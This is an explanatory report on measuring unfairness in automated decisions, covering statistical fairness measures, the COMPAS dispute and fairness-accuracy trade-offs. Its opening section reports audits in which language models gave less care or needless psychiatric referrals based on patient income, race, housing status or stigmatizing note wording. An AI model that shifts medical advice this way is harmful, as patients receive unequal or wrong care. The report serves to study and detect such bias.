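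One way to judge a changed answer is to ask what medical fact it depends on. A doctor may plan a different discharge for a patient with no home to go to, but it is much harder to think of a reason why income should affect whether a patient needs a scan.

### Audits of triage and treatment

In an audit published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income ones.

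Other labels led to more intervention. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models directed cases labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ more often toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for others. The patterns appeared in all nine models and held after correction for the large number of comparisons. The additional care is not necessarily better, because a needless psychiatric assessment takes time and can distract from the patient's original complaint.

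A model can treat identical cases differently even when it bases its answers on published medical research. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a 2026 preprint, tested one such system. It reports that the system's advice was consistent on triage, diagnostic tests and treatment, but not on mental health screening. The system recommended screening in 9% of responses when the case gave no background on the patient, and in 78% to 87% when the case described the patient as unhoused. Higher rates of mental illness among homeless people might justify some difference, but hardly one this large for the same complaint.

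Instructions to be fair are also unreliable. When Young and Matthews told the models to ignore age, gender, race and name, Gemini's bias against women shrank, but DeepSeek's barely changed. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had treated men and women almost equally, now rated men as less urgent in about 21% of pairs and women as less urgent in 17%.

The evidence on step-by-step reasoning conflicts. Lee and colleagues found that asking a model to reason before answering generally reduced differences between groups. In Young and Matthews' audit, it raised the share of changed urgency levels for four of the five models, including from 12.0% to 57.5% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek also rated the woman in a pair as less urgent more often than the man, and reasoning roughly doubled that gap, to about 9 percentage points. However, the reasoning prompt made all five models agree less with the nurses' original levels, so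 these results may reflect that particular prompt more than reasoning in general.

### Stigmatizing language as an input

Researchers can also keep the patient the same and change the tone of the notes. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes for four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 phrases in each note with wording that expressed doubt, assigned blame or maligned the patient, and left vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. They paired each version with 128 combinations of name, age, race and other personal details.

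The models chose among four treatment options, which for a sickle cell patient in severe pain ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a high dose of the opioid hydromorphone. All nine models shifted toward less intensive care when the notes were stigmatizing. A single stigmatizing sentence was enough to change decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Expressions of doubt reduced the intensity of care the most. The wording affected decisions far more than the patient's race, sex or other personal details.

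Some of the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone. In one pair, the neutral note describes a patient who has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them, while the stigmatizing note describes him as "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor. Only the neutral note includes a medical reason for strong painkillers, so part of the shift may be due to missing information. The scoring also treats the most comprehensive option as the best, which may not be true for every patient.

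*Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026), by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center, used real records from two US hospitals. According to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, the researchers paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked several models whom to see first. They judged the answers by the patients' outcomes, so they did not have to decide in advance which answer was best. Then they added one detail to the summary of the patient who later got worse. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail.

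Given neutral information, the models picked the right patient at a rate well above chance. Describing that patient as a heavy user of the emergency department made every model switch to the wrong patient in some comparisons. The worst combination of model and hospital switched in 9.4% of them. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies caused such switches in up to 9.5% of comparisons. Stigmatizing phrasing raised the rate of harmful switches by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points compared with neutral phrasing of the same idea. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

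Frequent visitors may be less urgent on average than other patients, so a model could have a statistical reason to move them down. In these comparisons, however, the switch meant passing over someone who did get worse. The outcome is also an imperfect guide to urgency, because it depends partly on the care each patient received. The other patient in a pair may have been just as urgent but recovered because staff acted quickly.

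### Studies that found no difference, and newer models

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and counted 22 that found bias. The evidence is less uniform than that count suggests. The review's table includes one study that found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between racial groups, one that found no significant racial or ethnic bias in health-related text from GPT-3.5, and one that found no gender bias when GPT-4 and Google's Bard identified emotions. A fourth found no significant bias in GPT-4's diagnoses, but found that it recommended urgent care more often to older people. Many of the findings of bias come from tasks such as writing recommendation letters and provide little evidence about treatment decisions. Omar and colleagues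 also warn that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

A test can also find no difference because it is too small. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* added "White" or "Black" to 45 written diagnostic cases. If race changed a model's answer in 4% of cases, a test of 45 cases would show about two changes on average, with a 16% chance of showing none.

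Larger tests have produced null results too. Lee and colleagues compared 12 combinations of race and sex across 2,280 versions of real emergency cases. OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant differences by race or sex. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet did, though not always in the expected direction. Three of the seven models gave white men the lowest priority, or tied them for it.

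Those seven models and the nine in the *Nature Medicine* audit all date from 2025 or earlier. The clearest evidence on models released in 2026 comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5.0, along with the older Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4. Stigmatizing wording affected all of them. Race and sex had much weaker effects, which fits the UT Southwestern result on race, but a weak average effect can hide a strong one in particular cases. Young and Matthews also audited Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that their bias against women was strongest for chest pain, which Huang and colleagues did not test. The results of these audits may not carry over to the stronger models released since.

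### What a swap test cannot show

A swap test shows whether an answer depends on a signal, but not whether either answer is right. For example, when Young and Matthews asked Gemini to reason step by step, it rated 93% of cases at the most urgent level. The remaining changes were split exactly evenly between men and women, but a hospital could not use the ratings to decide whom to see first.

The share of changed answers also does not indicate how many patients a model would harm. Young and Matthews deliberately included more of the most urgent cases than a hospital normally sees (17% of their sample, against 6% of the original records), so their percentages do not predict how often answers would change in practice. Their written cases also omit much of what a triage nurse would notice, such as how hard a patient is working to breathe, whether they can walk and what the ambulance crew reported.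 *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) swapped the patient's sex in cases given to a model trained to imitate triage decisions in French hospital records. It found consistent differences by sex, but cautions that conclusions about actual care would first require reassessment by clinicians who do not know the patient's sex, a chart review, or outcome data.

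As with the bail models, a test that changes only a patient's name or race can miss bias that comes from the rest of the record. If clinicians express more doubt in their notes about one group of patients, a model influenced by that doubt will recommend less care for that group. To detect this bias, a hospital would have to compare the model's errors across groups of real patients, using the notes as staff wrote them.

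The swap test also measures only the model's output, not what people do with it. A nurse who sees a level 3 for a woman with chest pain may raise it to a 2 after looking at her, or may accept it because the waiting room is full. Finding out which happens requires experiments with people, such as those on physicians using GPT-4 and on recruiters who see biased advice.

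## How unequal errors are measured and why the measures conflict

To find out whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, an auditor counts each group's correct and incorrect flags and turns the counts into a rate. Several rates are in common use, and a system can look fair by one and biased by another. In the dispute over COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica criticized in 2016, both sides calculated their rates correctly but disagreed about whether the score was fair to Black defendants. A few lines of algebra show why the rates can conflict when groups have different base rates.

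### The measures and the complaints behind them

In the formulas below, TP, FP, FN and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives in one group, and N is the group's size. The auditor calculates each measure for every group and compares the results.

| Measure | Formula for each group | Complaint if the groups differ |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | The system picks fewer people from one group. |
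| Selection rate among the qualified | TP / (TP + FN) | Good candidates from one group have a worse chance than good candidates from another. |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | The system flags more of the harmless people in one group. |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | The system misses more of the sick people in one group. |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | A flag is less trustworthy for one group. |
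| Calibration | Share with the outcome among people with score *s*, for every *s* | The same score means a different risk in each group. |

The selection rate among the qualified is 1 − FNR, so making one equal across groups makes the other equal too. People refer to the selection rate when a flag brings a benefit such as a job or a loan, and to the FNR when they are worried about missed cases.

Calibration and positive predictive value are also similar, but a well-calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values across groups at a given threshold, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose a court flags everyone with a risk above 50%. In one group, everyone flagged has a risk of 60%. In the other, half of those flagged have a risk of 60% and half have a risk of 90%. Even if every score is correct, the predictive value is 60% in the first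 group and 75% in the second.

### The four-fifths rule

Equal selection rates have a long history in US employment law. In 1978 federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. It compares selection rates as a ratio:

four-fifths ratio = selection rate of the group in question / selection rate of the most-selected group

If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.70. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). The employer can still defend the procedure, for instance by showing that a test predicts job performance.

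The rule allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, well within the rule, but the second group fails five times as often as the first. Anyone who applies the rule outside hiring has to decide which outcome counts as the "selection".

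The rule's legal position weakened in 2026. On June 9 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the US government legal advice, concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The Justice Department argued that the Guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules.

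According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Title VII has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims over unequal results. A growing number of states and cities also require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The ratio will therefore probably stay in use as a statistic even if the guidelines are rescinded.

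### Why equal predictive values produce unequal error rates

Chouldechova derives the conflict from an identity that holds for any group and any yes-or-no flag. Let *p* be the group's base rate.

1. The group has *p*N people with the outcome. The system flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so TP = *p*N × (1 − FNR).
2. Among the people flagged, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
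3. All the false positives come from the (1 − *p*)N people without the outcome, so FPR = FP / ((1 − *p*)N).

Putting the first two lines into the third, N cancels:

**FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 25%. The system has a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 40% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
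| Have the outcome | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those) | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged (one for every three correct flags) | 100 | 50 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 50 / 750 = 6.7% |

Among people who would have stayed out of trouble, those in group A are three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Group A has twice as many correct flags, so at the same PPV it also has twice as many wrong ones, and fewer people in group A would have stayed out of trouble, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

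A designer could make the false positive rates equal only by making another measure unequal. Flagging 100 more harmless people in group B would raise its false positive rate to 20%, but only half the flags there would then be correct, compared with three quarters in group A. Alternatively, the designer could flag far fewer people in group A. If its false positive rate fell to 6.7% and its PPV stayed at 75%, the system would correctly flag only 100 people there, and its false negative rate would be 80%, twice that in group B.

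The size of the conflict depends on how far apart the base rates are. If they were 26% and 25%, the same PPV and FNR would give false positive rates of 7.0% and 6.7%, a difference few people would challenge. The conflict also disappears if every flag is correct, because PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They set three conditions:

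- **Calibration within groups:** among people in each group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome. This is slightly stricter than asking only that a score mean the same thing in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

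A risk score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

The reason is short. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate *p*. Call the average score of people with the outcome *x* and of people without it *y*. Then

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so the left side is the same for both, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. When they differ, the equation can hold for both groups only if *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, meaning that everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. With the base rates from the table, if people with the outcome average 60% in both groups, people without it must average 40% in group A and about 13% in group B.

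The first exception, equal base rates, has limited practical use. In that case, the simplest score that meets all three conditions gives everybody the same number, so a judge cannot use it to tell people apart. More informative scores may also meet the conditions, but equal base rates do not guarantee that they will.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only in situations close to one of the exceptions. The result applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the software with experienced judges would not avoid it. The proof doesn't assume that the data are biased. It also isn't evidence that a particular gap is unavoidable, because a system can have a larger gap than the algebra requires.

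### The COMPAS dispute

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted someone as having reoffended if a new offense, other than a traffic ticket, led to a jail booking within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a flag.

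| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be flagged. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely to have a low score. A 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release program had already used the same kind of table on another risk scale, and found that the scale wrongly classified 43% of Black men as high risk, compared with 28% of White men.

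Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied by citing the measure in the last row. By that measure, a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Other researchers found that COMPAS also satisfied calibration. ProPublica replied that the test might look unbiased to judges, who are its customers, but looked very different to defendants, especially those it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

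Both sets of figures are right, and the identity connects them. For all defendants together, the positive predictive value was 61.4% and the false negative rate was 37.4%. If COMPAS had had those same values for both Black and white defendants, their base rates of 51% and 39% would still have produced false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. That gap is 16 points, while ProPublica found 21. The rest comes from a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which the small difference in predictive value only partly offsets. So Chouldechova's conclusion that the gap follows from equal predictive values and different base rates is mostly right, though those two conditions alone don't determine its exact size.

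Some critics thought a threshold of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but raising the threshold did not eliminate the gap. ProPublica found that, at the higher threshold, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly rated high-risk. Chouldechova also notes that a high threshold is hard to reconcile with published estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive.

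The gap matters to defendants if courts punish people for being flagged. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone flagged the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences would then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If a flag added 12 months, the COMPAS figures would mean about two and a half extra months on average for Black defendants who would not reoffend. If a flag instead brought help, such as drug treatment, the same gap would benefit them.

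### The objection about how risk is spread

A deeper objection to ProPublica's measure is that false positive rates can differ between two groups even when the groups have the same base rate, every score exactly matches the person's true risk, and the court uses one threshold for everyone.

Two invented groups of 1,000 people each have a 30% base rate of reoffending, and a court flags anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. In group C, 500 people have a risk of 20% and 500 have a risk of 40%. In group D, 750 people have a risk of 20% and 250 have a risk of 60%. The court flags nobody in group C, so the false positive rate there is zero. It flags 250 people in group D, including 100 of the 700 who would not reoffend, so the false positive rate there is 14%.

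Everyone flagged in group D would also have been flagged in group C at the same risk. The gap exists because risk is more spread out in group D, so more of its members are above the threshold. Someone who thinks fairness means treating equally risky people the same way will find nothing wrong here. On this view, an error rate doesn't isolate how the court treats people, because it also depends on who is in the group.

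After adjusting for prior crimes, age, gender and whether the person later reoffended, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. This only partly answers the objection, because COMPAS also uses answers to a questionnaire. If those answers help predict risk and differ on average between the groups, some difference in scores would remain after the adjustment even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

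But the objection assumes that the scores estimate risk correctly, and the records behind them may be wrong in ways that favor one group. It also does little for the 100 people in group D, who still bear a burden that nobody in group C bears. The dispute is partly about facts, such as whether arrests measure crime equally well for both groups, and partly about whether a court owes people the same treatment as others with the same apparent risk or an equal chance of avoiding a mistake.

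### Pooling many decisions

Even people who agree on a measure can get the wrong answer from it if they combine different decisions. The figures below are for two invented employers, each hiring for two jobs.

| | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio of lower to higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1, sales | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer 1, warehouse | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 |
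| **Employer 1, both jobs** | **75 of 200** | **75 of 200** | **1.00** |
| Employer 2, sales | 100 of 200 | 25 of 50 | 1.00 |
| Employer 2, warehouse | 5 of 50 | 20 of 200 | 1.00 |
| **Employer 2, both jobs** | **105 of 250** | **45 of 250** | **0.43** |

The first employer's pooled figures show no gap between men and women, although it favors men for the sales job and women for the warehouse job. A woman who applied for the sales job gains nothing from the preference for women in the other job. The second employer's pooled figures show a large gap, but it hires men and women at the same rate in each job. The gap arises because most women applied for the job that was harder to get. That may point to a real problem, for instance in how the employer advertises, but changing the hiring test would not fix it.

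The EEOC's text also pools results across the steps of a selection process. Under its "bottom line" approach, the agencies usually will not examine the separate steps if the final result shows no adverse impact. Suppose an automated test screens out many women and the interviewers make up for it by favoring those who remain. The final numbers may pass, even though the test has already turned away women who would have done well. The text makes exceptions, including for requirements that courts have found unrelated to the job, such as certain height or weight limits.

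An audit of final decisions and an audit of a decision support system's recommendations can therefore reach different conclusions, and both may be correct. Someone who wants to know whether the software is at fault needs to examine the recommendations as well as the final decisions.

### Small samples

Breaking the figures down by job avoids the pooling problem but leaves fewer people in each comparison. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written soon after the rule appeared, warned that the rule could produce large statistical errors, both by finding disparities where none exist and by missing real ones.

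The four-fifths test is often wrong when groups are small. If two groups of 20 applicants have the same true selection rate of 30%, one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 62% of the time by chance alone. With 500 applicants in each group, this happens only about 2% of the time. The test can also miss a real disparity. If the true rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70, and each group has 20 applicants, the disadvantaged group will still reach the four-fifths mark about 42% of the time.

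In large samples, by contrast, the ratio can pass the four-fifths rule even when the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If an employer selects 30% of one group and 25.5% of another, with 2,000 applicants in each, the ratio is 0.85 and passes. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 500 tries. An auditor therefore needs both a significance test, to judge whether a gap is likely to be real, and the ratio, to see how big it is.

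Estimating a group's error rates takes more data than estimating its selection rate, because each error rate uses only part of the group. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, 10% of them from a minority group, a disease that affects 5% of people would affect about five minority patients. Missing one more of those five would raise the group's false negative rate by 20 percentage points.

When numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's text allows evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. This is sensible, but it again means pooling data that may not be comparable. Five years of figures may combine an old version of the software with a new one, and another employer's figures may come from a very different set of applicants. Reporting each result with its margin of error, and combining only jobs or years that look alike, is more complicated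 than reporting a single ratio, but readers are less likely to misinterpret the results.

### Groups defined by two traits

A system can pass a test by race and a test by sex and still treat people of a particular race and sex badly. For example, if each of four groups has 100 qualified applicants, a system might select 40 of the Black women, 60 of the Black men, 60 of the White women and 40 of the White men. The selection rate is 50% for both races and both sexes, but a qualified Black woman is only two thirds as likely to be selected as a qualified Black man or a qualified White woman.

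The Uniform Guidelines call for employers to keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group, and their four-fifths rule refers to the rate for "any race, sex, or ethnic group". An employer who compared only those groups would miss the problem in this example.

COMPAS shows why testing a single trait is not enough. The score was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Figures by race alone would not have revealed this difference or shown whether the score overstated risk for Black women, White women or both.

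Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five racial or ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands make 30 combinations, and 1,000 applicants would leave an average of 33 in each. With 30 comparisons at the usual 5% level of significance, one or two would look suspicious by chance. It makes sense to choose in advance a few combinations where there is reason to expect trouble, and to check any surprises elsewhere on new data.

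### Unreliable outcomes

Selective labels leave some outcomes missing, and some recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Errors in the recorded outcomes distort some measures more than others.

*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data. This put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1%, when a simple correction gives 36.2%. The mistake also distorted the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

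Extra reoffenders can't affect the false positive rate, because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. The false negative rate is calculated only from reoffenders, and it stays the same if the extra ones have the same mix of high and low scores as the rest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction. The PPV is calculated from both groups, so removing ProPublica's surplus reoffenders would lower the overall PPV from 61% to about 52% if they had the usual mix of scores. The base rates of 51% and 39%, which Chouldechova took from the same data, are probably too high.

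A different fault in the records can reverse which measures are reliable. Suppose a system treats two groups of 1,000 people identically. In each group, 400 people reoffend, and the system flags 240 of them and 120 of the other 600. The true false positive rate is 20%, the false negative rate 40% and the PPV 67%. Now suppose police catch every reoffender in the first group but only half of those in the second, regardless of their scores. The second group's records then show 200 reoffenders, 120 of them flagged, and 800 non-reoffenders, 240 of them flagged. The false negative rate is still 40%, but the false positive rate appears to be 30% and the PPV 33%.

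An auditor would conclude that the system was biased against the second group, when the bias was in the policing. This is a realistic worry because Fogliato and colleagues found that the share of violent offenses that lead to an arrest differs by race. Before trusting a gap, an auditor should ask how the outcomes were recorded and recalculate the gap under a few plausible rates of missed or false entries. If the gap changes sign, the data can't show which group the system is biased against.

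### Choosing a measure for a decision

Since a system usually can't satisfy every measure, someone has to decide which matters most. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a definition. But the kind of decision the system supports narrows the choice considerably.

The case for comparing selection rates is strongest in hiring and admissions. Chouldechova considers the measure well suited to settings where law or policy favors admitting groups in equal proportion. It also avoids the problem of selective labels. Critics usually object that it ignores qualifications. An employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and at random among women, and the women hired would then do worse on average. The Justice Department objects that employers under pressure to equalize results will start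 choosing by race. A low ratio between two groups' selection rates is more defensible as a reason to examine a test than as proof that the test is unfair.

**Lending** has a clearer standard of merit, since a loan is either repaid or not. Equal selection among the qualified addresses the complaint of a reliable borrower whose credit file is too thin to show that they would repay. But a bank can't observe whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can compute the rate only by making assumptions about them. The measure also doesn't count the people who take on a loan they can't repay, and a default can harm them as well as the bank.

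There is a strong argument for looking at false positive rates when a flag can put someone in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant them. However, a false positive rate is easy to manipulate because its denominator includes every harmless person who is scored. If Broward County police had arrested about 1,640 more Black people who posed no danger, and COMPAS had correctly scored them all as low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen to the White rate of 23%. COMPAS would still have falsely flagged the same 805 people, and police would have arrested many others needlessly.

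For that reason, a court should look at the number of people wrongly flagged as well as the rate, and keep track of whom the police bring in. It also needs calibrated scores because, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, a judge who learns that the same score means a higher risk in one group has a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group.

In **diagnosis**, the false negative rate usually matters most, because a missed disease goes untreated. This rate is easier to check than in a bail court, provided doctors test both groups equally thoroughly. Where follow-up tests are painful or risky, the false positive rate matters nearly as much. Equal selection rates make little sense where a disease is more common in one group, since they would require doctors to treat healthy people or ignore sick ones.

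**Child protection** is harder because both kinds of error are serious. Equal predictive values would mean that an investigation is equally likely to find a child in need whichever group the family belongs to, which seems reasonable for families to demand. But predictive values depend on how risk is distributed above the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the agency applies the same standard to everyone. They also depend on what investigators decide to record as a finding. An agency that checked only predictive values could miss that it rarely flags endangered children in one group, so it also needs to compare false negative rates.

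Calibration is worth requiring wherever a person reads the score, but it is a weak guarantee. A lender could score every applicant from one neighborhood at the neighborhood's average default rate. The scores would be calibrated, but reliable borrowers there would get the same score as risky ones. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was roughly calibrated for cost, but not for illness.

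## What narrowing a gap costs in accuracy

Once an organization has chosen a fairness measure, it can adjust its system until the groups are equal on that measure. Developers call this requirement of equality a fairness constraint. As many developers expect, the constraint makes the system less accurate if the model, the data and the predicted outcome all stay the same. But an organization can often change all three, and the loss of accuracy may then shrink or disappear.

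### Why a constraint costs something when nothing else changes

Suppose an agency has many possible lists of people to help and picks the most accurate one, meaning the one that reaches the most people in need. If it considers only lists that treat two groups equally on some measure, it has fewer to choose from. The best of those can't be more accurate than the best overall, but it may be as accurate if the most accurate list already treats the groups equally.

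In an invented example, a program has 400 places for two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 300 people have a score of 0.8, 400 have 0.5 and 300 have 0.2. In group B, the numbers are 100, 200 and 700. The scores are calibrated, so 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 in each group need help. Overall, 500 people in group A and 320 in group B need help.

Exactly 400 people have a score of 0.8. Giving them the places reaches 320 people in need, but that is 48% of those in group A and only 25% of those in group B. To equalize these shares, the agency has to move *x* places from people in A who score 0.8 to people in B who score 0.5:

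(240 − 0.8*x*) / 500 = (80 + 0.5*x*) / 320

The solution is to move about 73 places. Each move lowers the expected number of people in need on the list by 0.3, so the list now reaches about 298 people in need, 22 fewer than before.

Now suppose the agency gets better information about the 200 people in group B who score 0.5, and uses it to rescore 100 of them at 0.8 and the other 100 at 0.2. There are then 500 people with a score of 0.8 for 400 places, so the agency can choose among them without losing any accuracy.

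| List | Places for A and B | People in need reached in A | People in need reached in B | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 300 and 100 | 240 (48%) | 80 (25%) | 320 |
| Equal shares | 227 and 173 | 182 (36%) | 116 (36%) | 298 |
| Equal shares with better data | 244 and 156 | 195 (39%) | 125 (39%) | 320 |

The third list is as accurate as the first, but 45 fewer people in need in group A get a place. When places are scarce, a change can make some people lose their place even if it doesn't reduce accuracy.

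### Compared with the best algorithm, or with judges

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues worked out the same problem for bail in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let *c* be the number of violent crimes that jailing one person must prevent to be justified. A court that would jail up to five people to prevent one violent crime has a *c* of 0.2. The net benefit of jailing a defendant is *p* − *c*, which is positive only if *p* is above *c*. Without a constraint, the best rule is therefore to apply the same threshold, *c*, to everybody.

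If the court must also jail equal shares of each group, or keep false positive rates equal across groups, the best rule is still to jail the riskiest people in each group first, but generally with a different threshold for each group. For example, the court might jail White defendants with a risk above 10% and Black defendants with a risk above 20%. It would then jail a White defendant with a 15% risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk.

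To estimate how much accuracy is lost by narrowing a gap, Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own risk model from the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, the county in the COMPAS dispute. Every rule they compared jailed 30% of defendants.

| Constraint | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of jailed defendants whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---|---|
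| Equal shares jailed | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal shares jailed among people with similar numbers of convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because under it 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants were jailed. Among defendants who committed no violent crime, the figures were 32% for Black defendants and 14% for White defendants.

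These figures compare a constrained algorithm with the best unconstrained one, but courts without an algorithm rely on judges. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated having a machine learning model choose whom to jail in place of judges. The study used more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, according to a Bureau of Justice Assistance digest of an earlier version, also titled *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. The model predicted missed court dates from the same case information the judges had, except race and ethnicity.

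With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Much of the gain came from the riskiest defendants. Judges had released about half of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, and people in this group missed court 3.6 times as often as defendants in general.

The researchers then required that Black and Hispanic people make up no larger a share of those jailed than of all defendants. Missed court dates still fell by 23.0% compared with the judges' decisions. For every 1,000 missed dates under the judges, the unconstrained model would lead to 753 and the constrained one to 770, about 2% more. Studies can therefore correctly find either that fairness reduces accuracy or that both improve, depending on whether they compare the constrained model with the best algorithm or with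 human judges.

The New York result comes from a simulation with two weaknesses. Nobody knows what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released, so the simulation relies partly on the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. It also assumes that the court follows the model. Judges who keep the final decision may override it, which would change the gains in both accuracy and fairness.

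### Why the cost is sometimes close to zero

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programs that had too little money to help everyone:

- mental health outreach for 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas;
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California;
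- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in San Salvador, El Salvador;
- help for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their target on a US crowdfunding site.

The first three came from work with government agencies, and the researchers devised the fourth from public data. They measured fairness as in the worked example, by the share of people in need in each group whom the program reaches. The gaps were large before any correction. In Johnson County, the share of people in need whom the models reached was typically 40% to 100% higher among White people than among Black people.

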